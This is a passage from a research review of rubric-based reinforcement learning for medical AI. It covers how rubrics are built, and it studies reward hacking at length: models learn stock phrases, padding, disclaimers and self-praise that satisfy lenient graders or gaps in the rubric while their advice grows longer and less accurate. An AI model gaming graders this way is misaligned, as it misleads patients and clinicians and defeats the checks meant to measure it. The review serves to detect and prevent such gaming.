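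Some systems vary the calculation. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by 3 instead of 4 and gives advantages of ±1.22. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are ±0.2.

The division removes the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42 also give advantages of ±1.41. Answers that differ only on a 2-point criterion about fluids can therefore change the model as much as answers that differ on an 8-point penalty for an unsafe drug. The weights affect which answer scores highest within a group, but they don't make one question count more than another.

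The algorithm also applies the same advantage to every word of an answer. If the answer that scored 0.6 gave the right dose and also cited an invented study that no criterion covers, both become more likely. Over many questions, the effects on habits unrelated to the score should roughly cancel out, but training will reinforce habits that tend to accompany high scores.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Reinforcement learning already worked well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) credits Constitutional AI with pioneering training on written criteria. That method, from 2022, applies one fixed list of principles to every answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gave each question its own rubric.

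GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions by turning a reference answer to each question into criteria. Each rubric has 7.5 criteria on average, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. One rubric gives its highest weight to recommending about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours for a man with severely acidic blood, because the reference answer recommends that dose. The reference answer cites "safe clinical guidelines" without naming any.

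Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GPT-4o mini to grade its answers against rubrics. On HealthBench, the best rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the same model trained on a single overall mark from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini also graded this test, so part of the gain may reflect quirks in its grading.

A second experiment helps to explain the gain. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

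| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each raised the score by about 8 points on their own, and by 12 together. Rubrics written by a model did as well as those written by physicians, but only when the model had a good answer to work from.

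### Where later systems get their criteria

For *Baichuan-M2*, from the Chinese company Baichuan, clinicians define what to assess, select criteria for each case from a model's suggestions, and weight each one from −10 to +10. Language models then expand these seed rubrics into a larger set, which the developers use to train a rubric generator. In a check on 100 cases, the generator's criteria were consistent with the clinicians' 92.7% of the time. This is weak reassurance, because GPT-4.1 made the comparison. Two criteria also counted as consistent if they assessed the same dimension, so a criterion with the wrong dose could match one with the right dose.

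*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) groups similar physician-written criteria from HealthBench and condenses them into 29 general ones, such as a rule against inventing clinical information. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 or 12 on average. When all 29 were applied to every question, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 5.1 out of 100 on the test, compared with 34.5 with selection. One of the 29 requires combination therapy, which is right for some diseases, but for a simple bladder infection this criterion would reward a needless second antibiotic.

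*CLR-voyance* takes its criteria from hospital records. The developers cut each patient's stay at a random point. The model in training receives only the record before the cut, while another language model receives the record of the whole stay and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric. If the doctors reduced a drug's dose after the cut, the rubric can give credit for recommending the reduction.

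This system comes closer than the others to the grading by outcomes that Kaul and Khurshid want. But the criteria mainly reflect what the doctors did next, which may not have been the best choice. The developers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years. That probably removes some bad decisions, but it also removes many of the sickest patients.

Zhu and colleagues build rubrics from criteria that three models have in common. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each generate 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model keeps at most ten that all three generated, and the researchers add two general ones. The grader gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. Two medical experts rated 99.3% of the shared criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model, though on only 17 questions.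 Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the three models may make the same error, and that the method drops a useful criterion if only one or two of them generate it.

Zhu and colleagues' rubrics also became less informative as training went on. All eight answers to a question got the same score 2.8% of the time in the first pass through the data and 7.7% of the time in the third, mostly because every answer got full marks. Tied answers all have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The researchers had a language model compare the tied answers in pairs, which produced a usable preference in about a tenth of these ties.

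### What the systems gained

The table gives each system's main result out of 100. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations.

| System | Baseline | Trained model | Test and grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baichuan-M2* | 46.2 (GPT-5) | 34.7 | HealthBench Hard |
| Yang and colleagues | 27.8 (same model, trained with one general criterion); 32.1 (trained with model-written rubrics) | 34.5 | Unseen HealthBench conversations, physicians' criteria, GPT-4.1 |
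| *CLR-voyance* | 75.3 (same model before training) | 78.0; 84.9 after merging | Its own rubrics, same kind of grader as in training |
| Zhu and colleagues | 6.3 (same model before training) | 39.0 | HealthBench Hard, GPT-4.1 |

Baichuan-M2's result is weak evidence about the effect of rubric rewards, because the comparison is with a rival company's model and Baichuan-M2 also learned from medical textbooks, 2 million example answers and problems with checkable solutions. At the time, GPT-5 was the only other model that had scored above 32 on this test.

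The comparison in *Health-SCORE* is better controlled, since the models differ only in the reward. The gain over model-written rubrics was a modest 2.4 points. The training criteria also came from the same collection of physicians' criteria as the test, which should favour the model trained on them. However, that model also did best on a separate Chinese benchmark.

In *CLR-voyance*, rubric training added less than 3 points, and merging the trained model's parameters with the original model's added another 7. The grader's agreement with clinicians was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.42. On HealthBench, which the developers didn't use for training, the merged model scored 41.5, up from 36.4.

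The *ConRub-Med* result is the largest and the hardest to interpret. A model with 4 billion parameters overtook GPT-5 Mini, which had helped write its criteria and scored 37.7. But on MedXpertQA, a difficult medical exam, the trained model scored 17.0, barely above its original 16.6, while GPT-5 Mini scored 45.1. The trained model's scores also fell from 76.4 to 71.8 on questions about research abstracts and from 87.3 to 74.7 on a test of following instructions. These results all come from a single training run.

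The model evidently learned to write answers that score higher on HealthBench without learning much more medicine. That may still help patients if, for example, it more often asks for missing information or explains when to seek help. The scores alone can't show how much of the gain helps patients.

### Guidelines as a source of rewards

None of these five systems derives its criteria directly from guidelines. Baichuan-M2 comes closest, since its developers trained it on guidelines at an earlier stage and drew some of its questions from them. The criteria themselves come from clinicians and models. Two of the 29 criteria in *Health-SCORE* require an answer to follow the "latest clinical guidelines", but they don't specify which ones, so the grader has to rely on its own knowledge, which may be outdated.

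Some other systems use guidelines more directly, though not as rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) trains a model on guidelines from the American College of Radiology, which rate how appropriate each type of scan is in a given situation. The model is rewarded for choosing the correct rating, for its format and, in some versions, for reasoning that resembles an expert example. Many rubrics lose the guideline's distinction between scans that are usually appropriate and those that only may be, but this approach preserves it. However, it works only for questions whose answer is one of a few fixed labels.

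*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a model for liver cancer whose reward combines "guideline consistency" with accuracy, interpretability and clinical evidence.

Developers could also train models on a guideline benchmark such as CPGBench. But CPGBench gives credit only for making the target recommendation in the next reply, so a model could learn to recommend treatment before asking the questions needed to choose it.

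### Why a reward needs a better rubric

Training keeps producing new answers and reinforces whatever earns points. Zhu and colleagues made three passes through 5,166 questions, with eight answers to each question per pass, for a total of about 124,000 answers and 1.4 million verdicts. Random grading mistakes should mostly cancel out over so many verdicts, but consistent ones will not.

If a grader always accepts "assuming she isn't pregnant and her kidneys are fine" as a check for pregnancy and kidney function, the mistake raises benchmark scores only for models that happen to write such a phrase. In training, an answer with the phrase earns 6 more of the urinary rubric's 22 points than an otherwise identical answer, so the phrase becomes more common with each round. The average score can rise by as much as 0.27 (6/22) even though the model still never asks for the kidney result.

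Missing criteria also matter more when rubric scores are used as rewards. Farrow and colleagues found that HealthBench's rubrics usually fail to register a wrong dose. A reward with the same gap gives the model no reason to keep its doses right as it learns to add what the rubric covers. Baichuan's developers noticed that answers tended to "cover everything", and they added a bonus for shorter answers that already scored well. Yang and colleagues' model wrote shorter answers after training, but they warn that it could still have learned stock phrases or needless disclaimers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* divides such failures into grader failures and rubric failures.

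Testing on similar rubrics can't rule these problems out, even with new questions and a different grader. Yang and colleagues also put the selected criteria in GPT-5's prompt without training it. Its score for awareness of context rose from 22.5 to 49.7, while accuracy rose only from 64.4 to 68.6. GPT-5's medical knowledge hadn't changed, but its prompt now described what a good answer should contain. Some of the new answers were probably more useful, but a higher total score would not show whether the gain came from that or from better knowledge of treatment.

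Clinicians who compare answers without the rubric provide more independent evidence. In *CLR-voyance*, two orthopaedic surgeons and two family physicians did this without knowing which model wrote each answer. The surgeons preferred the trained model to the original in 89.5% of comparisons and to GPT-5 in 85.6%. The family physicians preferred it to the original in 62.7% but to GPT-5 in 48.0%.

The trained model's answers were about 8,300 characters long, nearly three times the length of GPT-5's. The surgeons valued this thoroughness, while the family physicians objected to long lists of tests that a clinic with limited resources couldn't justify. The clinicians also found that the model sometimes proposed new drugs without mentioning those the patient already took, risking a dangerous interaction. The developers now suggest adding a criterion for drug interactions.

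## How training exploits graders and gaps in the rubric

Gaming means raising the rubric score without improving the advice, whether or not anyone intends it. The undeserved points can come from a grader error, in which the grader gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or from a rubric gap, in which the grader applies every criterion correctly but no criterion covers a fault in the answer.

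The urinary infection rubric shows how both differ from real improvement and from random grading noise.

| Cause of the change | Example | Score | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | The model starts asking about pregnancy and the eGFR | Up 6 | Better |
| Random noise | The grader accepts a borderline answer on one run and rejects it on the next | Up or down 6 | Unchanged |
| Grader error | The model writes "assuming her kidneys are fine", and the grader always counts this as a check | Up 6 | No better |
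| Rubric gap | The model starts recommending ibuprofen for pain, even at an eGFR of 38 | Up 2 | Worse |

### Random errors and learnable errors

Random grading errors weaken the training signal but usually don't reverse it. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a share *a* of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share *b* of met ones, regardless of how the answer is worded. Meeting a criterion then raises the chance of credit from *a* to 1 − *b*, a difference of 1 − *a* − *b*. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, checking for pregnancy and kidney function still earns an average of 4.2 extra points, compared with 6 without grading errors.

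A grading error tied to particular wording, such as always accepting "assuming her kidneys are fine", is more dangerous than a random error because training reinforces the phrase. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that whether errors are random or follow a pattern matters more than how often they occur. In one study it cites, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. In another, a grader that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and coding, and some other models tolerated random errors much less well.

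A grader can be repeatable and still easy to game. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs on a set of professional questions. That shows little random noise, but a grader that accepted the kidney phrase every time would also look perfectly repeatable.

### Training with a weak and a strong grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, measures the two sources of gaming separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they used GPT-4o mini as a weak grader in one run and gpt-oss-120b as a strong grader in another, keeping all other settings the same.

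Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel. They graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They then calculated how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{rejected share} = \frac{\text{newly credited points that all three panel models reject}}{\text{all newly credited points}}$$

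If a model newly earned 18 points on the urinary rubric and the whole panel rejected the 6 points for checking pregnancy and kidney function, the rejected share would be 6/18, or 33%.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Rejected share of new credit, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Rejected share of new credit, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
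| HealthBench score before medical training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Highest HealthBench score during training | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| Last HealthBench score | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The 65% is a share of the newest credit, not of the whole score. It could rise partly because the model had already made the easy real improvements, leaving grading mistakes as a larger part of any new credit. But the weak grader's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which is what gaming would produce. Repeating the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same increase in the rejected share, so the increase wasn't limited to one small model.

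Training with the weak grader still helped somewhat. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36. On HealthBench, the model lost about a fifth of its gain after the peak but finished well above where it started. The main problem was that training past the peak made the model worse while the weak grader's score still indicated progress.

The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 separate verdicts. Macro-F1 was 76.3 for the weak grader, 80.2 for the strong one and between 79.7 and 80.9 for the panel's members. The strong grader matched the experts about as well as each panel member did. Requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes the measure cautious, but all three could make the same mistake. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be credit that a doctor would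 have allowed.

### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues also used models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs into three groups of similar size, so the shares are approximate. The examples below pair invented answers with criteria from a rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. The rubric comes from RubricHub, the collection that supplied the study's rubrics.

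| Error | Share | What the criterion requires | Answer wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion accepted as the whole | 36.0% | Says the injury is much less common after age 5 and very rare after 7 | "It is less common after age 5." |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | Explains that the injury becomes unlikely because the bone widens and the ligament strengthens | "Older children rarely get it." |
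| A related topic accepted as the exact claim | 29.4% | States that the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | "This is a common childhood injury." |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one. The proportion of each kind of error was almost the same for both graders and barely changed during training, so a stronger grader seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. The errors occurred even though the grading prompt explicitly required every part of a criterion to be met.

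Rubric writers can prevent some of these errors. Med Evidence Bench, written by physicians, allows only one behaviour per criterion, which should prevent most errors of the first kind. Exact wording, such as "asks for the eGFR or uses the value given", makes the other two kinds less likely.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Better grading can't fix a gap in the rubric. To look for such a gap, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's medical answers before and after training with the strong grader. Three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. Because the judges were the same, a difference in their ability can't explain the reversal.

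The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Training with the weak grader lowered the overall medical rating by about 2.3 points, compared with 1 point with the good grader. A good grader therefore helped even on qualities that the rubric mostly didn't cover.

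The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the reversal, because under them an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong should score lower" than a shorter, fully accurate one. No doctor took part in this comparison, and doctors may differ about length, as the surgeons and family physicians did in *CLR-voyance*. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to personal preference.

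The effect was smaller on HealthBench, whose questions the model had not seen in training. Factual correctness fell from 4.78 to 4.36 and the overall rating from 4.64 to 4.41. Excluding ties, most judges without the rubric preferred the original model in 57% of these conversations, compared with 82% for the study's own medical questions.

One likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, presence-based criteria, which ask whether a fact, warning or format appears, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor.

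This evidence is correlational. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims than other answers to the same question, but the proportion of claims that were wrong was nearly the same. The answers may have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Shan and Shao describe the weight on presence-based criteria as the mechanism behind the result, but the study doesn't establish this. Testing it would require retraining the same model with more weight on errors, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for later work.

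Farrow and colleagues' finding that most inserted errors leave rubric scores unchanged makes the explanation plausible.

### Credit for content that isn't there

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) study an extreme form of grader error they call "vacuous credit". In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) and whether this varies by region. A criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it full credit.

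To measure how often credit depends on the required content, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. In the first version, it removed the content that the target criterion required and kept the general statements. In the second, it removed general statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often each grader still gave credit.

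| Grader | Required content removed | General statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content thus made surprisingly little difference to the grades, assuming GPT-5.5 removed all of it. The newer grader did better but still credited more than two-thirds of the answers that lacked this content.

One such mistake can reverse what a model learns from an answer. Suppose four answers to the urinary question deserve 8, 10, 12 and 12 points. Their average is 10.5, so training should make the 8-point answer less likely. If the grader wrongly gives that answer 6 more points for a kidney check, its score rises to 14 and the average to 12, so training makes the worst answer more likely.

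The problem also arises with physicians' criteria. Fan and Yoon used each of these two graders to train Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations. In both cases, the training score rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell.

Their remedy has the grader rate three things from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

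$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction}, \text{coverage}, \text{support})$$

An answer that doesn't ask where the patient lives should score 0 for coverage and so earn nothing. The system also rewrites vague criteria during training, gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails, and has a small separate model check whether it can find key facts in the answer.

The results are positive but less impressive than the headline comparison suggests. The table gives accuracy scores on HealthBench Hard. Dr. GRPO is a variant of the training algorithm that, among other changes, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

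| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.83 | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.24 | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.23 | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric beats ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but it leads Dr. GRPO by less than a point and falls slightly behind it with the smaller Qwen model. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be chance. For Qwen3-4B, removing the checks on content and evidence lowered the score by 1.22 points, which suggests that they help somewhat. The rewritten criteria did little by themselves. The model scored only 9.04 when trained again with the final version kept fixed.

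### Planted biases

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which mistakes a grader makes, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on the usual rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing phrase, praise of the answer itself or a particular format. They tested each feature on HealthBench and on a general set of instruction-following tasks.

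The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. On HealthBench, it began exploiting blessing phrases around step 68, the chosen words around step 91 and self-praise around step 460. It never exploited the format bonus there, perhaps because it rarely produced that format by chance.

| Training on HealthBench | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
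| Bonus for blessing phrases | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, leaving the model worse than before training. The model exploited features sooner if they already tended to occur in good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with the good content. The same could happen with phrases such as "see your doctor if symptoms persist", which are common in good medical answers and easy to add to bad ones. But this evidence comes from six runs of one small model, and a planted bonus is simpler than the mix of biases in a real grader.

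### Detecting gaming during training

The most direct test for gaming is to have a stronger grader periodically check a sample of answers. If its score levels off or falls while the training score rises, the model is probably gaming the training grader. Checking only a sample makes the test practical, but the test can miss errors that both graders make.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt and collect ten answers to each question. They then compare the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to those answers without the rubric (*ℓ*₀) and with it (*ℓ*₁):

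$$\Delta = \ell_0 - \ell_1$$

The difference is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. It closely followed the panel's score in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak grader, developers who used the difference to decide when to stop training would have stopped at about the right time. However, it can't detect a gap in the rubric, because it measures how closely the model follows the rubric. In the strong-grader medical run, it kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

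Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log, which contains the questions, rubrics, answers and scores but no information about the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, suggests a shortcut the model may have learned, measures how common it has become, and narrows down when it began. The best version located the start of gaming in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had a single planted bias, so the agent might do less well when a model exploits several subtle errors at once.

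### Changing the criteria or the graders

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make gaming harder by ignoring a random part of each rubric at each training step. They grade every answer to a question on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time, while a generally better answer does well whichever criteria remain.

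One study trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the grader, then tested it on HealthBench Hard. Without dropout, the model's score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o mini for the same answers rose to 72%.

| Criteria ignored at each step | Highest score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Criteria that only GPT-4o mini accepted |
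|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |

Dropout slowed the later decline but barely changed the best score. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have had about as good a model. Most of the over-crediting also remained. Ignoring about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because too few were left to describe a good answer.

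The gain of 1.9 points could also be partly chance, since most results come from single runs. When Yang, Guo and colleagues ran the same medical setting twice with a smaller model, the averages were 26.2% and 23.1%. This difference also weakens the case for a variant that drops similar criteria together. They report that the variant beat ordinary dropout by 2.8 points in this setting, but that figure compares the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, the variant was 1.1 points behind.

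For medical use, developers would probably want to exempt some criteria from being dropped in training. If the penalty for recommending nitrofurantoin at a low eGFR applied only half the time, training would discourage that recommendation less. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest protecting such criteria but haven't tested it.

Another approach is to use two graders and ignore the answers on which they disagree most. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Averaging the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, lower than the 0.338 from DeepSeek alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most raised the averaged graders' result to 0.347. The best combination, which also gave more weight to the more confident grader, reached 0.364.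 But it used GPT-4o mini as a grader in training, and GPT-4o mini also graded the test, so the model may have partly learned that grader's preferences.

Two graders can't correct a mistake they share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier graders made such similar errors that their votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

Liu and colleagues also show that a grader's strength depends on how developers use it. They trained a model with gpt-oss-120b, the strong grader in the Scale AI study, and its score on a sample of HealthBench fell from 0.266 to 0.208. The grader read the rubric and gave each answer one overall rating instead of judging each criterion separately. Some of the drop may come from truncation, because the test cut off answers at about 4,000 characters and 97% of the trained model's answers reached that limit.

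None of these methods fills gaps in the rubric, because ignoring criteria or adding graders doesn't help catch a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training.

### Medical questions, but not guideline criteria

All the main training experiments used medical questions, but none took its criteria directly from guidelines.

| Study | Medical questions used in training | Source of the medical criteria |
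|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | RubricHub | Language models |
| Fan and Yoon | HealthBench, research abstracts and dental images | Physicians for HealthBench; templates or language models for the rest |
| Wang and colleagues | HealthBench | Physicians, plus the planted bonus |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues | RubricHub | Language models |
| Liu and colleagues | The *Rubrics as Rewards* set | A language model, from reference answers |

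Some of the synthetic criteria are easy to game. The rubric for nursemaid's elbow gives credit for using each of two synonyms for the injury at least twice, including the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and having a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Even if a grader applied all three correctly, meeting them would not help a worried parent. Carefully converting a guideline into a rubric shouldn't produce criteria like these, so a guideline-based rubric might be harder to game in this way.

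Guideline criteria may be more open to other errors, however, because a criterion that follows the guideline faithfully often has several parts. "Recommends nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for 3 days if the eGFR is 45 or more" specifies a drug, a dose, a frequency, a duration and a condition. A grader that accepts a partial match could credit an answer that omits the condition. Splitting the criterion into five would make each part easier to grade, but an answer could then earn four-fifths of the points while ignoring the patient's kidney function. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) directly tests this weakness of adding up points.

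## How points are combined, and why padding can offset a missed decision

The standard score adds up points regardless of which criteria they came from. In the urinary infection example, the doctor asked how to treat the infection. Answer A recommends trimethoprim at the right dose and checks for pregnancy and kidney function, but gives no other advice. Answer B makes the same checks, explains when to seek help, and recommends paracetamol and fluids, but doesn't say whether to prescribe an antibiotic. Only A answers the doctor's question, but A earns 8 + 6 points and B earns 6 + 4 + 2 + 2, so both score 14/22, or 0.64.

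### Three alternatives to adding points

A must-have rule gives zero to any answer that misses a chosen criterion, in this case the antibiotic. Conjunctive scoring puts criteria into groups and gives a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in that group. If the antibiotic and the checks form one group worth 14 points, and the other advice forms a second worth 8, an answer that misses the antibiotic can score at most 8. A threshold rule ignores the weights and passes any answer that meets at least three criteria.

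| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the points | 14/22 | 14/22 |
| Zero without the antibiotic | 14/22 | 0 |
| Two all-or-nothing groups | 14/22 | 8/22 |
| At least three criteria | Fails (2 met) | Passes (4 met) |

The must-have rule protects best against padding, because extra advice can't make up for the missing decision. But the whole score then depends on one criterion being right. NICE only says to "consider" an antibiotic, so the rule would wrongly give zero to an answer that discussed a back-up prescription and left the choice of drug to the doctor. Using the rule in training would also encourage a model to name an antibiotic for every patient.

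Grouping is less drastic, but the result depends on which criteria go together. If the antibiotic were grouped with fluids, and the checks with pain relief and advice on when to seek help, A would complete neither group and score 0, while B would score 12/22. The groups therefore need to reflect how the parts of the decision depend on one another.

The threshold puts the answers in the wrong order because it counts advice on fluids as much as the choice of antibiotic. It would work better if the criteria were about equally important.

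### Vetoes for dangerous errors

*GAPS* gives zero to any answer with a critical error. An answer that recommends nitrofurantoin at an eGFR of 38 would therefore drop from 8/22 to 0, however good the rest of its advice. Missing a must-have criterion does not zero the score, despite the name. The points for these criteria are added to the rest, so B would lose only the points for the antibiotic.

The veto matters most where models are least reliable. Claude Opus 4 triggered 3.3% of the critical-error criteria on factual questions and 25% on questions with incomplete or conflicting evidence, though there were only seven questions of the second kind.

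Med Evidence Bench has a similar veto. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* lists changing a reported value, misusing a threshold, and leaving out a required calculation among the safety-critical errors, so the veto also covers some omissions. The size of each penalty affects a separate safety score but not the main one. An answer that misuses one threshold therefore gets a main score of zero, the same as an answer with several dangerous errors.

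A veto on harmful statements can encourage vagueness. An answer that names no drug can't name a contraindicated one, so B avoids the veto by not mentioning antibiotics and keeps the 14 points it earns elsewhere. Developers can counter this by also giving zero to answers that leave out the decision, provided the guideline clearly requires it.

### A minimum number of criteria

*ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of a case's 30 criteria. Above that, credit rises evenly. If an answer meets *s* criteria, its credit is

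$$\text{credit} = \frac{\max(0,\ s - 9)}{21}$$

Nine criteria earn nothing, 10 earn 4.8%, 15 earn 28.6% and 30 earn 100%.

Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at 10 to match the average for physicians' answers to 285 of the cases. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. The threshold is a comparison with doctors, and missing it doesn't mean an answer is unsafe.

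The threshold rule does stop a few scattered points from looking like partial competence. In one case, a patient receiving immunotherapy for cancer may have developed lung inflammation as a side effect. The 11 models tested met 27.6% of the criteria on average, but all left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps. None reached the threshold, so all scored zero.

However, the rule doesn't specify which ten criteria an answer must meet, and the benchmark has no explicit penalties for unsafe advice. Models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the case-specific ones. In about half the cases, an answer could in principle reach the threshold of ten on generic criteria alone. Only about 1% of the answers that reached the threshold did so this way. That is reassuring for a benchmark, but a model trained on this score would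 have more reason to learn to rely on generic criteria. It would also get no reward for improving an answer from four criteria to nine.

The threshold lowered GPT-5.2's score from 52.1% to 32.9% and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 39.6% to 17.8%, but it left the 11 models in the same order as a simple average of the criteria.

### What a model learns from added points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, tests whether training a model on summed points teaches it to write answers like B. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions from RubricHub, whose rubrics typically have 20 to 30 criteria. The language model Doubao-mini judged each criterion, and a program added up the weighted points. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

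They then tested the model on HealthBench with two sets of criteria, neither of which was used in training. The first set contains the criteria written for each conversation and gives the ordinary rubric score. The second contains the shared consensus criteria, about two per conversation, such as giving a clear emergency referral or asking about missing context.

The ordinary score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and its consensus score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, most of the drop came early, with the consensus score falling from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

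One test conversation consists of the message "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One criterion requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. Another answer ran for 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911.

### The price of a name and of a decision

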